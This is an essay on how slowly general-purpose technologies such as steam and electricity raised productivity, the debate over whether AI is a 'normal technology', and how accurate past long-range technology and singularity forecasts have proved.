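Steam and electricity are general-purpose technologies, meaning that many industries adopt them and build on them. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates how much steam added to the growth of output per worker in Britain. The estimate includes the engines, railways and steamships available to workers, and the savings as these became cheaper and better. The last column of the table compounds the paper's annual figures.

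| Period | Added to growth each year (percentage points) | Added to output per worker over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 0.6% |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 | 4.1% |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 | 8.5% |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 | 13.2% |

On these figures, steam had made the average British worker only about 1 per cent more productive by 1830, six decades after Watt's patent. By 1910 the gain was about 29 per cent.

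One reason for the delay was that water wheels worked well. In 1830 steam and water each supplied 165,000 horsepower to the British economy. Watt's engine also burned a lot of coal, about 12.5 pounds an hour per horsepower. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds in the middle of the century, but they needed much stronger boilers, which engineers took decades to develop. In a typical Lancashire cotton mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Early steamships carried so much coal that they had little room for cargo. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farmers used hardly any.

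Railways spread much faster than steam power did in mills. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in British railways equalled 30 per cent of the country's annual output. Railways account for 0.16 of the 0.20 points that steam added each year between 1830 and 1850. Railway companies could build new lines from nothing, while mill owners had less reason to switch to steam because their water wheels still worked.

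Crafts measured productivity, which is only part of social change. Life in a spinning town could change greatly while national productivity hardly moved. His estimates also leave out indirect benefits, such as industry moving to better locations. He thinks these were negligible before 1850 and larger afterwards, so including them would make steam's effect look even more delayed.

Electricity followed a similar course. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), the economist Paul David tried to explain why productivity was growing so slowly during a wave of inventions in microelectronics and communications by comparing the computer with the dynamo, which generates electricity. The light bulb dates from 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But at the turn of the century only 3 per cent of homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5 per cent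 of the mechanical drive in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article on David's work. Electricity's main boost to American growth came about forty years after the first stations opened.

Factory buildings caused much of the delay. As History News Network explains, a steam-powered factory ran on a single huge engine, so its owner stacked the floors around it and connected every machine by belts that all moved at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with one big electric motor kept the belts and the stacked floors, and gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. The owner could then put the machines on one floor, in the order the work passed between them, and switch each on only when needed. But this usually required a new building, so it made sense to wait until the old one wore out.

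Crafts puts the delay for steam at about eighty years after Watt's engine, twice as long as for electricity. Computers were faster still. Together with other information technology, they added 0.68 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. Crafts suggested that the real puzzle might be why people had expected so much of computers so soon. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, so the shrinking delays don't show that AI will take twenty years or less.

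### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan apply this history to AI. They published an essay in 2025 and have continued the argument in a newsletter of the same name. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, hold that many "speed limits" stand between a new AI capability and its economic effect. Companies have to build products and change how their staff work, and they have to satisfy regulators. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their argument, divides the process into four stages:

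- Invention produces a new method, such as a better way to train a model.
- Innovation turns the method into a product.
- Adoption is the decision by people and firms to use the product.
- Diffusion is the slow change in organisations, laws and habits that lets them use it well.

The four stages together take decades. Kapoor and Narayanan use "normal" to mean something like electricity, so they do not expect the final effect to be small. Narayanan sums up the prediction as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same" in his slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*.

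A claim Google made in May 2026 illustrates the gap between the first two stages. The company announced that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt, at a cost of $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues noted that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google had not released it or the code. Students often write simple operating systems, so the agents might have drawn on existing ones. The critics accepted that the experiment was further evidence that AI agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. But for the system to change anyone's working day, somebody would have to maintain it, fix its security holes and persuade people to move their files to it.

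Kapoor and Narayanan also object to judging their thesis by the latest model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they suggested that readers who came to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might not quite understand the thesis. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute the thesis, which is mainly about what happens after a model exists.

The speed limits protect people from rapid change much better than from harm. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI to break into a computer. For misuse, they argue instead that society can strengthen its defences in time. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but not of the risks, citing cyberattacks and biological weapons. He seems right to separate the two, because the slow spread of AI through offices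 is no evidence that a disaster would also come slowly.

### If machines did the adopting

Many of the bottlenecks in the spread of steam and electricity were people. Engineers had to learn new skills, and owners had to be convinced that a new factory was worth the money. The best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that machines able to do every human job would remove these bottlenecks too. Unlike an electric motor, such machines could draw up the plans for a new factory, negotiate the loan, write to the regulator and manage the builders.

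Firms might not even need new factories to use AI. They already know how to take on a recruit. They provide an email account and a manager, and the recruit learns the job in a few months. If an AI could learn a job in the same way, a firm could use it without reorganising anything. New companies staffed by AI could also compete with the old ones from the start, as the railways did with canals.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes part of this case by asking what role people would have once machines had replaced their brains as well as their muscles. If an AI can learn and generalise as people do, it is hard to see why anyone would call it normal. *AI is not normal technology*, published a year after the original essay, accepts that AI may spread slowly but disputes that this makes it normal.

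This reply depends on machines that can do every job, and part of the dispute is over how they would be developed. *Lab vs. Life* compares Kapoor and Narayanan's account with "AI 2027", a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation in its own laboratory. On Kapoor and Narayanan's account, progress comes from alternating between research and real use. For example, an AI learns to run a hospital partly by working in hospitals, which are slow to adopt AI.

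The disagreement is therefore about how much an AI can learn about a job without doing it. Programming and mathematics are well suited to learning in a laboratory, because a computer can check many of the answers immediately. A hospital manager may wait years to find out whether a decision was good, and may never know what would have happened otherwise. So an AI's progress in mathematics is weaker evidence of how well it could manage a hospital than it may seem. But an AI with a very general ability to learn might need only as much experience as a person does, and a company could then copy what it had learned to every hospital at once.

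Even if machines could do every job, two kinds of bottleneck would remain. Some are physical, such as having to wait a year to see whether a medicine is safe. Others depend on people's consent. A law that requires a doctor to sign prescriptions applies however competent AI becomes, and voters can keep it for as long as they like. Customers can also go on preferring a human teacher or priest.

Withholding consent is harder when there are competitors. In his 2009 chapter *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that when one country blocked growth in the past, others kept growing and eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. If the same applies to AI, a rule that slows down one country may last only while its rivals have similar rules.

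### What the data from 2026 can settle

American firms are adopting AI quickly compared with earlier technologies, but most still don't use it. In a US Census Bureau survey, 22 per cent of firms reported using AI in July 2026, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (by the economist Alex Tabarrok, 2026) discuss these figures. If the share kept rising by half a point a month, half of all firms would be using AI in early 2031. It could happen sooner, because new technologies often spread fastest midway through their adoption.

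A firm where one person drafts letters with a chatbot may also count as "using AI", just like a firm that has automated its accounts. Narayanan's slides include an early estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Programming is a better test because programmers took up AI early and enthusiastically. MIT Sloan (2026) reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

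The bottleneck formula shows how the first two figures could be consistent. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180 per cent) and changes nothing else, releases rise by 30 per cent when coding takes up about 36 per cent of the work. That share is plausible, since a software team also has to decide what to build, test it, review it and support users. The calculation is only a rough illustration, because 180 per cent is the top of the range and some of the extra code may be of little use.

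The downloads suggest another bottleneck after apps are released, because doubling the number of apps doesn't give people more time to use them. If AI took over testing and reviewing as well, releases might catch up with coding, but people's attention would still be limited. Software use could grow past that limit if AI systems became the main users, though it would then be harder to say what the extra software was doing for people.

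So far these figures fit Kapoor and Narayanan's account. Thompson also found the economy behaving as it would with any other general-purpose technology. In the spring of 2026, growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. But their critics would expect much the same for now, because no machine can yet do every job. Future data on programming could help to decide between the two views. If AI takes over the rest of the work and releases begin to rise as fast as code, human labour was the bottleneck, which would strengthen the critics' argument. If releases still lag, something other than labour is holding them back.

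### What would stay the same

If the critics are right and machines eventually do every job, the world would change much more than it did with steam power, and it would be a mistake to assume that the basic conditions of human life are fixed. Bostrom calls this assumption the static view and finds it implausible. There are at least a thousand times as many people as when everyone hunted and gathered, and they live perhaps three times as long. The static view requires believing that humanity has only just reached its final condition, at a time when things seem to be changing faster than ever.

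Bostrom calculates that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half-century, it would be almost fifty times larger by 2100. At 3 per cent a year, the slower rate he gives for the most recent three decades, it would be about fifteen times larger. Even that would transform most countries without a singularity. He also describes changes other than economic growth. If people could keep the death rate of a 20-year-old, they would live for about a thousand years on average. If a computer could run a detailed copy of a person's brain, which Bostrom calls an upload, the copy might live through a year in an hour.

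The laws of physics would not change. In the debate over Vinge's essay in the late 1990s, some critics pointed out that a superintelligence could not send a signal faster than light, and that mathematicians have proved some problems too hard for any practical computer to solve. A superintelligence would also have to wait for the results of experiments. For an upload that lives a year in every hour, the one-year trial of the medicine would seem to last 8,760 years.

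Competition would probably continue too, and it could become harsher. The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that the poor could never become permanently better off, because they would have more children until food ran short again. He was wrong about rich countries, where people chose to have fewer children. But Bostrom notes that uploads could copy themselves without limit. If a thousand uploads doubled in number every month, there would be four million within a year, all needing computing power. Wages could then fall to the cost of running the computer, leaving uploads with only enough to survive, as Malthus predicted for the poor.

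Competition could also end under what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a world order with only one independent decision-maker at the top. A singleton could stop wars and arms races and limit how often uploads copied themselves. But if it made a bad decision, no rival would be left to do better. Whether competition survives therefore depends on who ends up in control, which the speed of technology does not determine.

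Some goods stay scarce no matter how rich everyone becomes. Only one person can win a race or own the best view in a city, and not everyone can be famous. Economists call these positional goods, because their value depends on a person's position relative to others. Hassabis hopes AI will stop one person's gain from being another's loss. It might do so for energy and food, but it can't for positional goods, because one person can move up a ranking only if someone else moves down.

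It is logically impossible for everyone to come first, but technology might change human nature so that people no longer care about their rank or feel miserable about it. Bostrom expects that drugs and other technologies could let people reshape their own personalities and emotions. Someone could then remove their desire for status, much as people now take pills to reduce their appetite.

Institutions are harder to judge. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who treat AGI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions, "leaving only pure, undiluted progress". Vinge's early critics made the related point that a superintelligence trying to change the world would need money, materials and the cooperation of others, so for some time it would have to work at the pace of the organisations it dealt with. This argument is strong while people own most of the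 land, factories and power stations, but it weakens as machines take over more of the economy and can deal with each other instead.

### Which kinds of "everything" remain possible

Taken literally, "everything will change" is false. The speed of light will stay the same, and each race will still have only one first place. The weaker claim that AI will eventually affect nearly every human activity is quite likely true. Electricity did this in the richer countries within a century, and AI could do the same without triggering an intelligence explosion.

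Everything could change within a few years, but that would take much more than faster AI research. Machines would have to be able to do almost every job, including the work of bringing machines into firms and hospitals. People would have to allow this, or competition would have to leave them little choice. Physical processes such as building power stations and testing medicines would also have to speed up, or matter less than they do now.

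Faster technology would lead most directly to faster economic growth, up to whatever limit the remaining bottlenecks set. Handing decisions over to machines does not require very fast growth, because a government or company could do it with quite ordinary AI just to save money. Changes to bodies and minds depend on particular discoveries about ageing and the brain, and on whether people want to use them. People's values could change as a result of those discoveries, or because power passed to machines with other aims.

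## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Anyone who gives a date for the singularity is forecasting technology ten, twenty or forty years ahead. Research institutes, armies and space agencies have made forecasts that far ahead since the 1960s, and the dates for many of them have now passed. Researchers who checked them report success rates from 14 to 89 per cent. Much of that range arises because they chose different forecasts and marked them differently.

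### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. The book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation that Kahn, a nuclear strategist, had co-founded. It lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century.

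Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on the list after the century ended, on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant that it had not happened yet. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers. It gave its worst ratings to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

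Averaging the ratings can give odd results. If five experts give a forecast a 2, one gives it a 1 and two give it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although six of the eight think it came true. If four experts give it a 1 and four give it a 3, it passes, although only half the panel thinks it came true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, accepts that ratings on this kind of scale shouldn't be averaged, but doubts that a better method would change the overall result much.

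Muehlhauser was more interested in how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their list, which could mean several things. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and described these as even bets, give or take a factor of five, which puts the chance of each between one in six and five in six (83 per cent). Everything on the main list was supposed to be more likely than that, so they must have given each item a chance of more than 83 per cent, which would make them hugely overconfident.

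About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication came true, but no other field did better than 50 per cent. Albright suggests that forecasters had a trend to extend in computing because computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, but they had no similar trend for hibernation.

### Hundreds of forecasts and a 30 per cent rule

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 reports, including *The Year 2000*. Each forecast was for at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned the study to learn how far it could trust such reports, and selected the ones to include.

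Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date, so a thirty-year forecast could be off by nine years. If the forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to fall within it. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 succeeded, or 35 per cent. Technology forecasts succeeded about as often as the rest, at 37 per cent. Economic forecasts had the lowest success rate, at 18 per cent.

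The forecasting method also seemed to matter. Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 49 per cent of the time, after Mullins removed a few extreme cases, while forecasts based on asking experts succeeded only 17 per cent of the time. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single exercise that the RAND Corporation, another American research organisation, ran in 1964. Some were very strange. One predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the American army had used the bazooka since 1942.

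Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time, and concluded that every method beats guessing. The test can't show that, because it assumes a method is at least as good as guessing and looks for strong evidence that it is worse. The experts' success rate of 17 per cent is below the rate for guessing, but not far enough below to reject that assumption. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds the 21 per cent estimate unconvincing, and notes that old forecasts rarely came with the fixed set of possible answers that would allow a better comparison.

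Long forecasts did no worse than shorter ones in this study, with a success rate of 34 per cent at ten years and 37 per cent beyond twenty. But the permitted error grew with the length of the forecast, which made longer forecasts easier to count as successes. Mullins also found that events came early about as often as late. That comparison leaves out every predicted technology that never arrived, because nobody can say how late an event is until it has happened.

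### Weapons for 2020

The most favourable record comes from the American army. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. Their sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists scored the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave partial credit for technologies that had only some of the predicted features. The average score was 0.76.

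Kott and Perconti gave a technology full marks if, in any country, it was on sale, in experimental use, or a working prototype that had passed its tests. They didn't require any army to rely on it, because armies may not buy a new weapon until they have a war to fight. But they marked strictly in one respect, by deleting the forecasters' cautious phrases. For example, "It is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available" became "X will be available".

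They also tried two looser measures. If a mark of at least half counted as correct, the success rate was 81 per cent. It was 89 per cent if a forecast counted as correct whenever researchers were still making progress on the technology and still thought it worth pursuing, even if the weapon didn't exist. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), the same team stood by its results and put the accuracy at 76 per cent or better, depending on the definition.

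This study found the same difference between fields that Albright did. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Two independent studies, with different forecasts and judges, have therefore found computing easier to forecast than machinery. This is mildly encouraging for predictions about AI, but less so for Kurzweil's predictions about the human body, which depend on biology and medicine as well as computers.

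Kott and Perconti compare their result with that of Fye and colleagues, who found in 2013 that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts of 11 years or more succeeded. Fye's team came from the same firm as Mullins and also used the 30 per cent rule, yet Mullins's figure for technology was more than twice as high. One difference is that Open Philanthropy had chosen Mullins's reports partly for their analytical rigour. If careful reports do contain better forecasts, Fye's figure may be closer to the accuracy of ordinary forecasting, and Mullins's to that of forecasting at its best.

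They also describe a small study in which forecasters in 1981 considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. They were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin would do that well only about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably knew something.

### The science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, believes that AI could make this the most important century in human history. A common objection is that past predictions about the distant future were usually wrong. To test this, he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. They were famous for their stories, so he was not selecting people remembered for being right.

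Arb searched about a third of the writers' essays, interviews and other non-fiction, but none of their fiction, and marked hundreds of predictions as right, wrong or ambiguous. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. His percentages exclude the ambiguous ones. The last two columns of the table include them, first as failures and then as successes.

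| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Success rate without ambiguous cases | If they all count as wrong | If they all count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Karnofsky called the overall record "fine", and Arb's verdict was similar. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) described the writers as not great but not terrible. Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and look at photographs on their telephone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did badly, especially on the predictions that Arb rated as difficult, where he got one right and 16 wrong.

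Futurists have scored poorly when other people graded their predictions. One critic graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, holding their predictions to the exact wording and date. Among those who had been specific enough to score properly, the best got about 10 per cent right and the physicist Michio Kaku got about 3 per cent.

### How the same forecast can pass and fail

Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth. He added that, perhaps in only fifty years, a man might conduct his business from Tahiti or Bali "just as well as" from London. Arb marked this as correct. Karnofsky agrees, but he takes "conduct his business" to mean making a business call.

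On that reading, Clarke was right, since by 2014 anyone with a mobile phone could ring London from a beach in Bali. But he may have meant that a man could do his whole job from there with no loss, which was wrong. A London surgeon or shopkeeper can't work from Bali, and in 2014 most office workers still had to go to the office. The date is uncertain too. Karnofsky lists this as a prediction about 2000, when doing business from Bali would have been much harder, while Clarke's "fifty years" points to 2014. The prediction's difficulty is also disputed. Arb first rated it as above the trend of its time and later as merely on trend, but Karnofsky preferred the first rating.

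Vague wording is very common in old forecasts, and it is the main reason their accuracy is hard to judge. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A computer had beaten the world chess champion by then, so the forecast was right if playing chess counts as having a high IQ.

Even when a forecast is clear, whether it counts as correct can depend on the scoring rule. Muehlhauser also lists a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 in about 2005. The prediction was wrong as worded, but it counts as correct under Mullins's rule, which allows a 28-year forecast to be off by eight years.

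Judges also differ when they follow the same instructions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model find and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov, using a scoring system like Arb's. The model and Arb both identified ten of the same predictions and gave seven of them the same score. The model generally gave lower scores than Arb, even after Spicer had adjusted its instructions to bring the two sets of scores closer together.

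How the forecasts were chosen probably affects the results at least as much as how they were scored. Arb's list includes many cautious predictions. Heinlein gets credit for saying that nobody would travel through time, and Karnofsky found that many of Clarke's successes were predictions that progress would not be too exciting. The critic who scored the Wikipedia futurists excluded statements that something "may" happen, since nothing could prove them wrong, and the futurists who remained had built careers on bold claims. So a rate of 47 per cent for Clarke and 3 per cent for Kaku doesn't mean that Clarke was fifteen times better at forecasting.

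Good forecasters are also easy to find in hindsight. In the mid-1990s, Microsoft's executives wrote memos that described in some detail how the web browser could become as important as an operating system. Their deep knowledge of the industry probably helped. But people remember those memos because they were right, and hardly anyone collects the memos of executives who were wrong.

Karnofsky argues that current AI forecasts deserve more trust than Asimov's because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them and have practised putting honest probabilities on their beliefs. That practice should help, since it addresses the fault that Muehlhauser found in Kahn and Wiener. It is less clear that the extra hours will help, because *The Year 2000* came out of years of work at a research institute, yet its rate of 45 per cent is almost the same as the rate for Asimov's casual remarks. The two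 sets of predictions may not have been equally difficult, but comparing them provides no evidence that effort alone improves a forecast.

### Kurzweil's 86 per cent

The argument over scoring matters most for Kurzweil, because he and his supporters cite his record as a reason to believe his dates for the singularity. He has claimed 86 per cent accuracy, based on a count of 147 predictions in which 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two out.

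Independent judges have scored Kurzweil's predictions much lower. Karnofsky summarises two projects that assessed the predictions he made in 1999. Of those for 2009, the judges found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Of those for 2019, they marked 52 per cent as simply false, and failures outnumbered successes by nearly three to one. A stricter check of a published list that supporters cite for the 86 per cent figure found that only 7 per cent of the predictions had come true as worded.

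The middle estimates seem the most useful. The 7 per cent score comes from counting a nearly correct prediction the same as a ridiculous one, while the 86 per cent score depends on generous readings by people who admire him. The scores for 2009 and 2019 also suggest that his predictions got worse the further ahead he looked, which is a bad sign for those about 2029 and 2045.

Kurzweil's failed forecast about life expectancy illustrates his method. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. People's expected remaining years would then increase as they aged. But life expectancy was rising by only about 0.3 years a year worldwide, mostly because poor countries were catching up with rich ones, and by about 0.2 in the United States. His prediction had not come true by 2011.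 In 2016 he gave the date as 2029, so the predicted date had slipped by eighteen years in the fifteen years since 2001.

Extending trends was the most successful forecasting method in Mullins's study, and Kurzweil is famous for using it. But in this case he assumed the trend would accelerate, and he started from too high a rate. He had better data on computing power, and his forecasts of it were more accurate. Karnofsky thinks that if AI transforms the world this century, Kurzweil will look prescient but a little early.

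### Dates for the singularity

There are fewer forecasts of the singularity itself, and most of the famous ones are for dates that have not yet passed. The table applies Mullins's rule to four of them, allowing a 30 per cent error on single dates and leaving Vinge's range unchanged.

| Forecast | Predicted event | Date | Counts as a success if it happens | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
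| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | By about 2010 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | AI at human level | 2029 | 2020 to 2038 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | People merge with machines | 2045 | 2033 to 2057 | Open |

Good's forecast was wrong even allowing ten extra years. But he had called the machine only more likely than not, and events that are slightly more likely than not often fail to happen. His forecast was also easier to prove wrong than many, because his definition of the machine was so demanding that nobody could claim a chess computer met it.

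Vinge's forecast allowed a wider margin of error. He gave thirty years, until 2023, only for the technological means of creating superhuman intelligence, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event itself came before 2005 or after 2030. A generous judge could say that the means existed by 2023 but have not yet been fully used, or even accept Altman's announcement and count Vinge as already correct. By Vinge's own definition, the event hasn't happened, and about four years remain until 2030.

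Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 seemed extreme to most people in 1999. It now looks much more plausible because it is close to the date Hassabis gives for AGI, but both could be wrong. Their forecasts may also be harder to judge than von Foerster's date for an infinite population, which everyone could agree had failed.

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they were writing, so many people in different decades thought it was about twenty years away. The early forecasts were wrong. A forecaster who says "twenty years" today, as others did in the 1970s, could still be right, but the repetition suggests that the number partly reflects habit.

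Armstrong and Sotala also tested a well-known suspicion, sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law, that forecasters place the event just before the end of their own lives, when it could still save them from death. If so, older forecasters would give nearer dates, and the predictions would cluster shortly before each person's expected death. They compared the dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such cluster. A forecaster who always says "twenty years" will name a date within his own lifetime at 40 and probably beyond it at 75, without any wishful thinking about death. Good lived eight years past his deadline, and Vinge died in 2024, before his had arrived.

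### When progress was faster than expected

In all these mistakes about AI, the forecasters expected too much too soon. More recently, many have expected too little. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, how AI would do on several tests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that the typical expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on such tests.

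Good general forecasters did worse than the specialists here. They tend to succeed by assuming slow change, which is usually right over a few months or years but was badly wrong for AI and mathematics.

But the boldest forecasters overestimated the speed of progress. "AI 2027" describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write it, later graded its early predictions and found that events had moved more slowly than in the scenario. Real progress was thus faster than most experts expected but slower than "AI 2027" predicted, so people can cite the scenario as evidence that forecasters exaggerate or the Olympiad as evidence that they are too timid.

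Kokotajlo and Lifland deserve credit for checking their own forecasts, since forecasters who expect no one to check have little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone involved in even the most famous long-range studies of the past had gone back to check their accuracy.

These recent results cover only a few years, and most are about tests. The slow spread of AI through businesses shows that a system can pass a test long before it changes anyone's work. An expert who underestimated the Olympiad result might therefore still be right about how AI will affect hospitals.

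### Forecasting something that has never happened

A typical success rate, say 40 per cent, is a poor estimate of the chance that a singularity forecast will come true, because most of the scored forecasts were about a single device or quantity, such as a satellite or the population of a country. A singularity would need many things to happen. If it required four independent developments, each with a 45 per cent chance, the chance of all four happening would be about 4 per cent. But the developments might not be independent. A machine that could do all human research might bring many of them at once, and their chances would then rise or fall together.

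Mullins tried to predict whether a forecast would succeed from its method, subject, length and origin, but no combination worked well enough to use. So we can't use these features to judge whether a forecast of the singularity is reliable.

The most accurate forecasts extended trends, particularly in computing. This supports forecasts that AI will keep improving at roughly its present rate for some years, but gives much less support to forecasts of a sudden break, because a trend can't be reliably extended past a break. The scored lists contain no example of anyone correctly predicting such a break decades ahead and then describing the world after it.

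Predictions about society have a worse record than predictions about machines. The economy was the hardest subject to predict in Mullins's study, and a singularity would be an economic event as well as a technical one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades testing experts on politics and economics, sees no evidence that they can predict anything beyond the very obvious ten years ahead. Muehlhauser found in Tetlock's data that accuracy fell less over three to five years than he had expected, but hardly any of the ten-year forecasts had come due by then.

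This gives sceptics little support, because "Nothing like that will happen before 2050" is also a long-range forecast, and experts have lately been making similar mistakes about AI. The scored records show roughly how often predicted changes fail to happen, but they leave out events that nobody predicted, so we don't know how often great changes come unforeseen. Kott and Perconti consider this omission perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, because an army can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from one that never arrived. A forecaster who named ten real technologies but missed the one that decided the next war would score 100 per cent.

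Karnofsky argues that we should take forecasts about AI seriously even if the record of past forecasts is poor. They may be right about half the time if they are like Asimov's, or worthless if they are like Heinlein's, and he thinks that mixture is enough. This is a reasonable case for preparing, since people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. But it depends on how much would be at stake, and we can't work out how likely the AI forecasts are to come true from the science-fiction writers' record.

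Better evidence would take a long time to collect. Muehlhauser describes the ideal study as a series of experiments in which people use different methods to make many precise long-range forecasts, and researchers wait at least ten years to see who was right. If someone started it now, the first results would arrive in 2036, several years after the dates Vinge and Kurzweil gave for machines to match or overtake humans.

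## Can the size of a change be predicted without its date and form?

Most of the scored forecasts gave a device and a year, and many were wrong about the year. Someone who expects a singularity can accept this record and still argue that an enormous change is coming, whatever its date or form.

Muehlhauser, in *Futurism's Track Record*, gives this reply some support. He thinks educated opinion nearly always greatly underestimates what technology will make possible. Futurists do much better, provided they respect known physics, but they tend to expect things too soon. They have also shown little ability to predict which working inventions will sell or how a technology will affect society in the long run.

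He calls these views impressions, formed by tracking down old predictions and reading histories of invention, and he would have liked someone to write a doctoral thesis on the subject. His readers saw the danger of remembering only the forecasters who were strikingly right or wrong. One mentioned Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe", which features networked home computers. Another replied that the magazines printed so much science fiction that you could find a match for almost any invention.

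If nobody yet knows whether a technology is feasible, Muehlhauser looks at which way informed opinion is moving. More intellectuals believed in human-level AI in 1980 than in 1955, and more still when he was writing, so he counted Good and Turing as winning the argument. That may be reasonable, but his good opinion of futurists then partly assumes that they are right about AI, so we can't use it as evidence that they are.

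The scored records give slightly firmer support. In Fye's study, where long-range forecasts did so badly, each event had to happen close to a stated year. Kott and Perconti report that only 38 or 39 per cent of those forecasts succeeded even when the stated year was within ten years. The army forecasts scored far better, and their judges mostly had to decide only whether a weapon or sensor existed in some working form. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the difference in scores is what you would expect if feasibility is easier to predict than dates.

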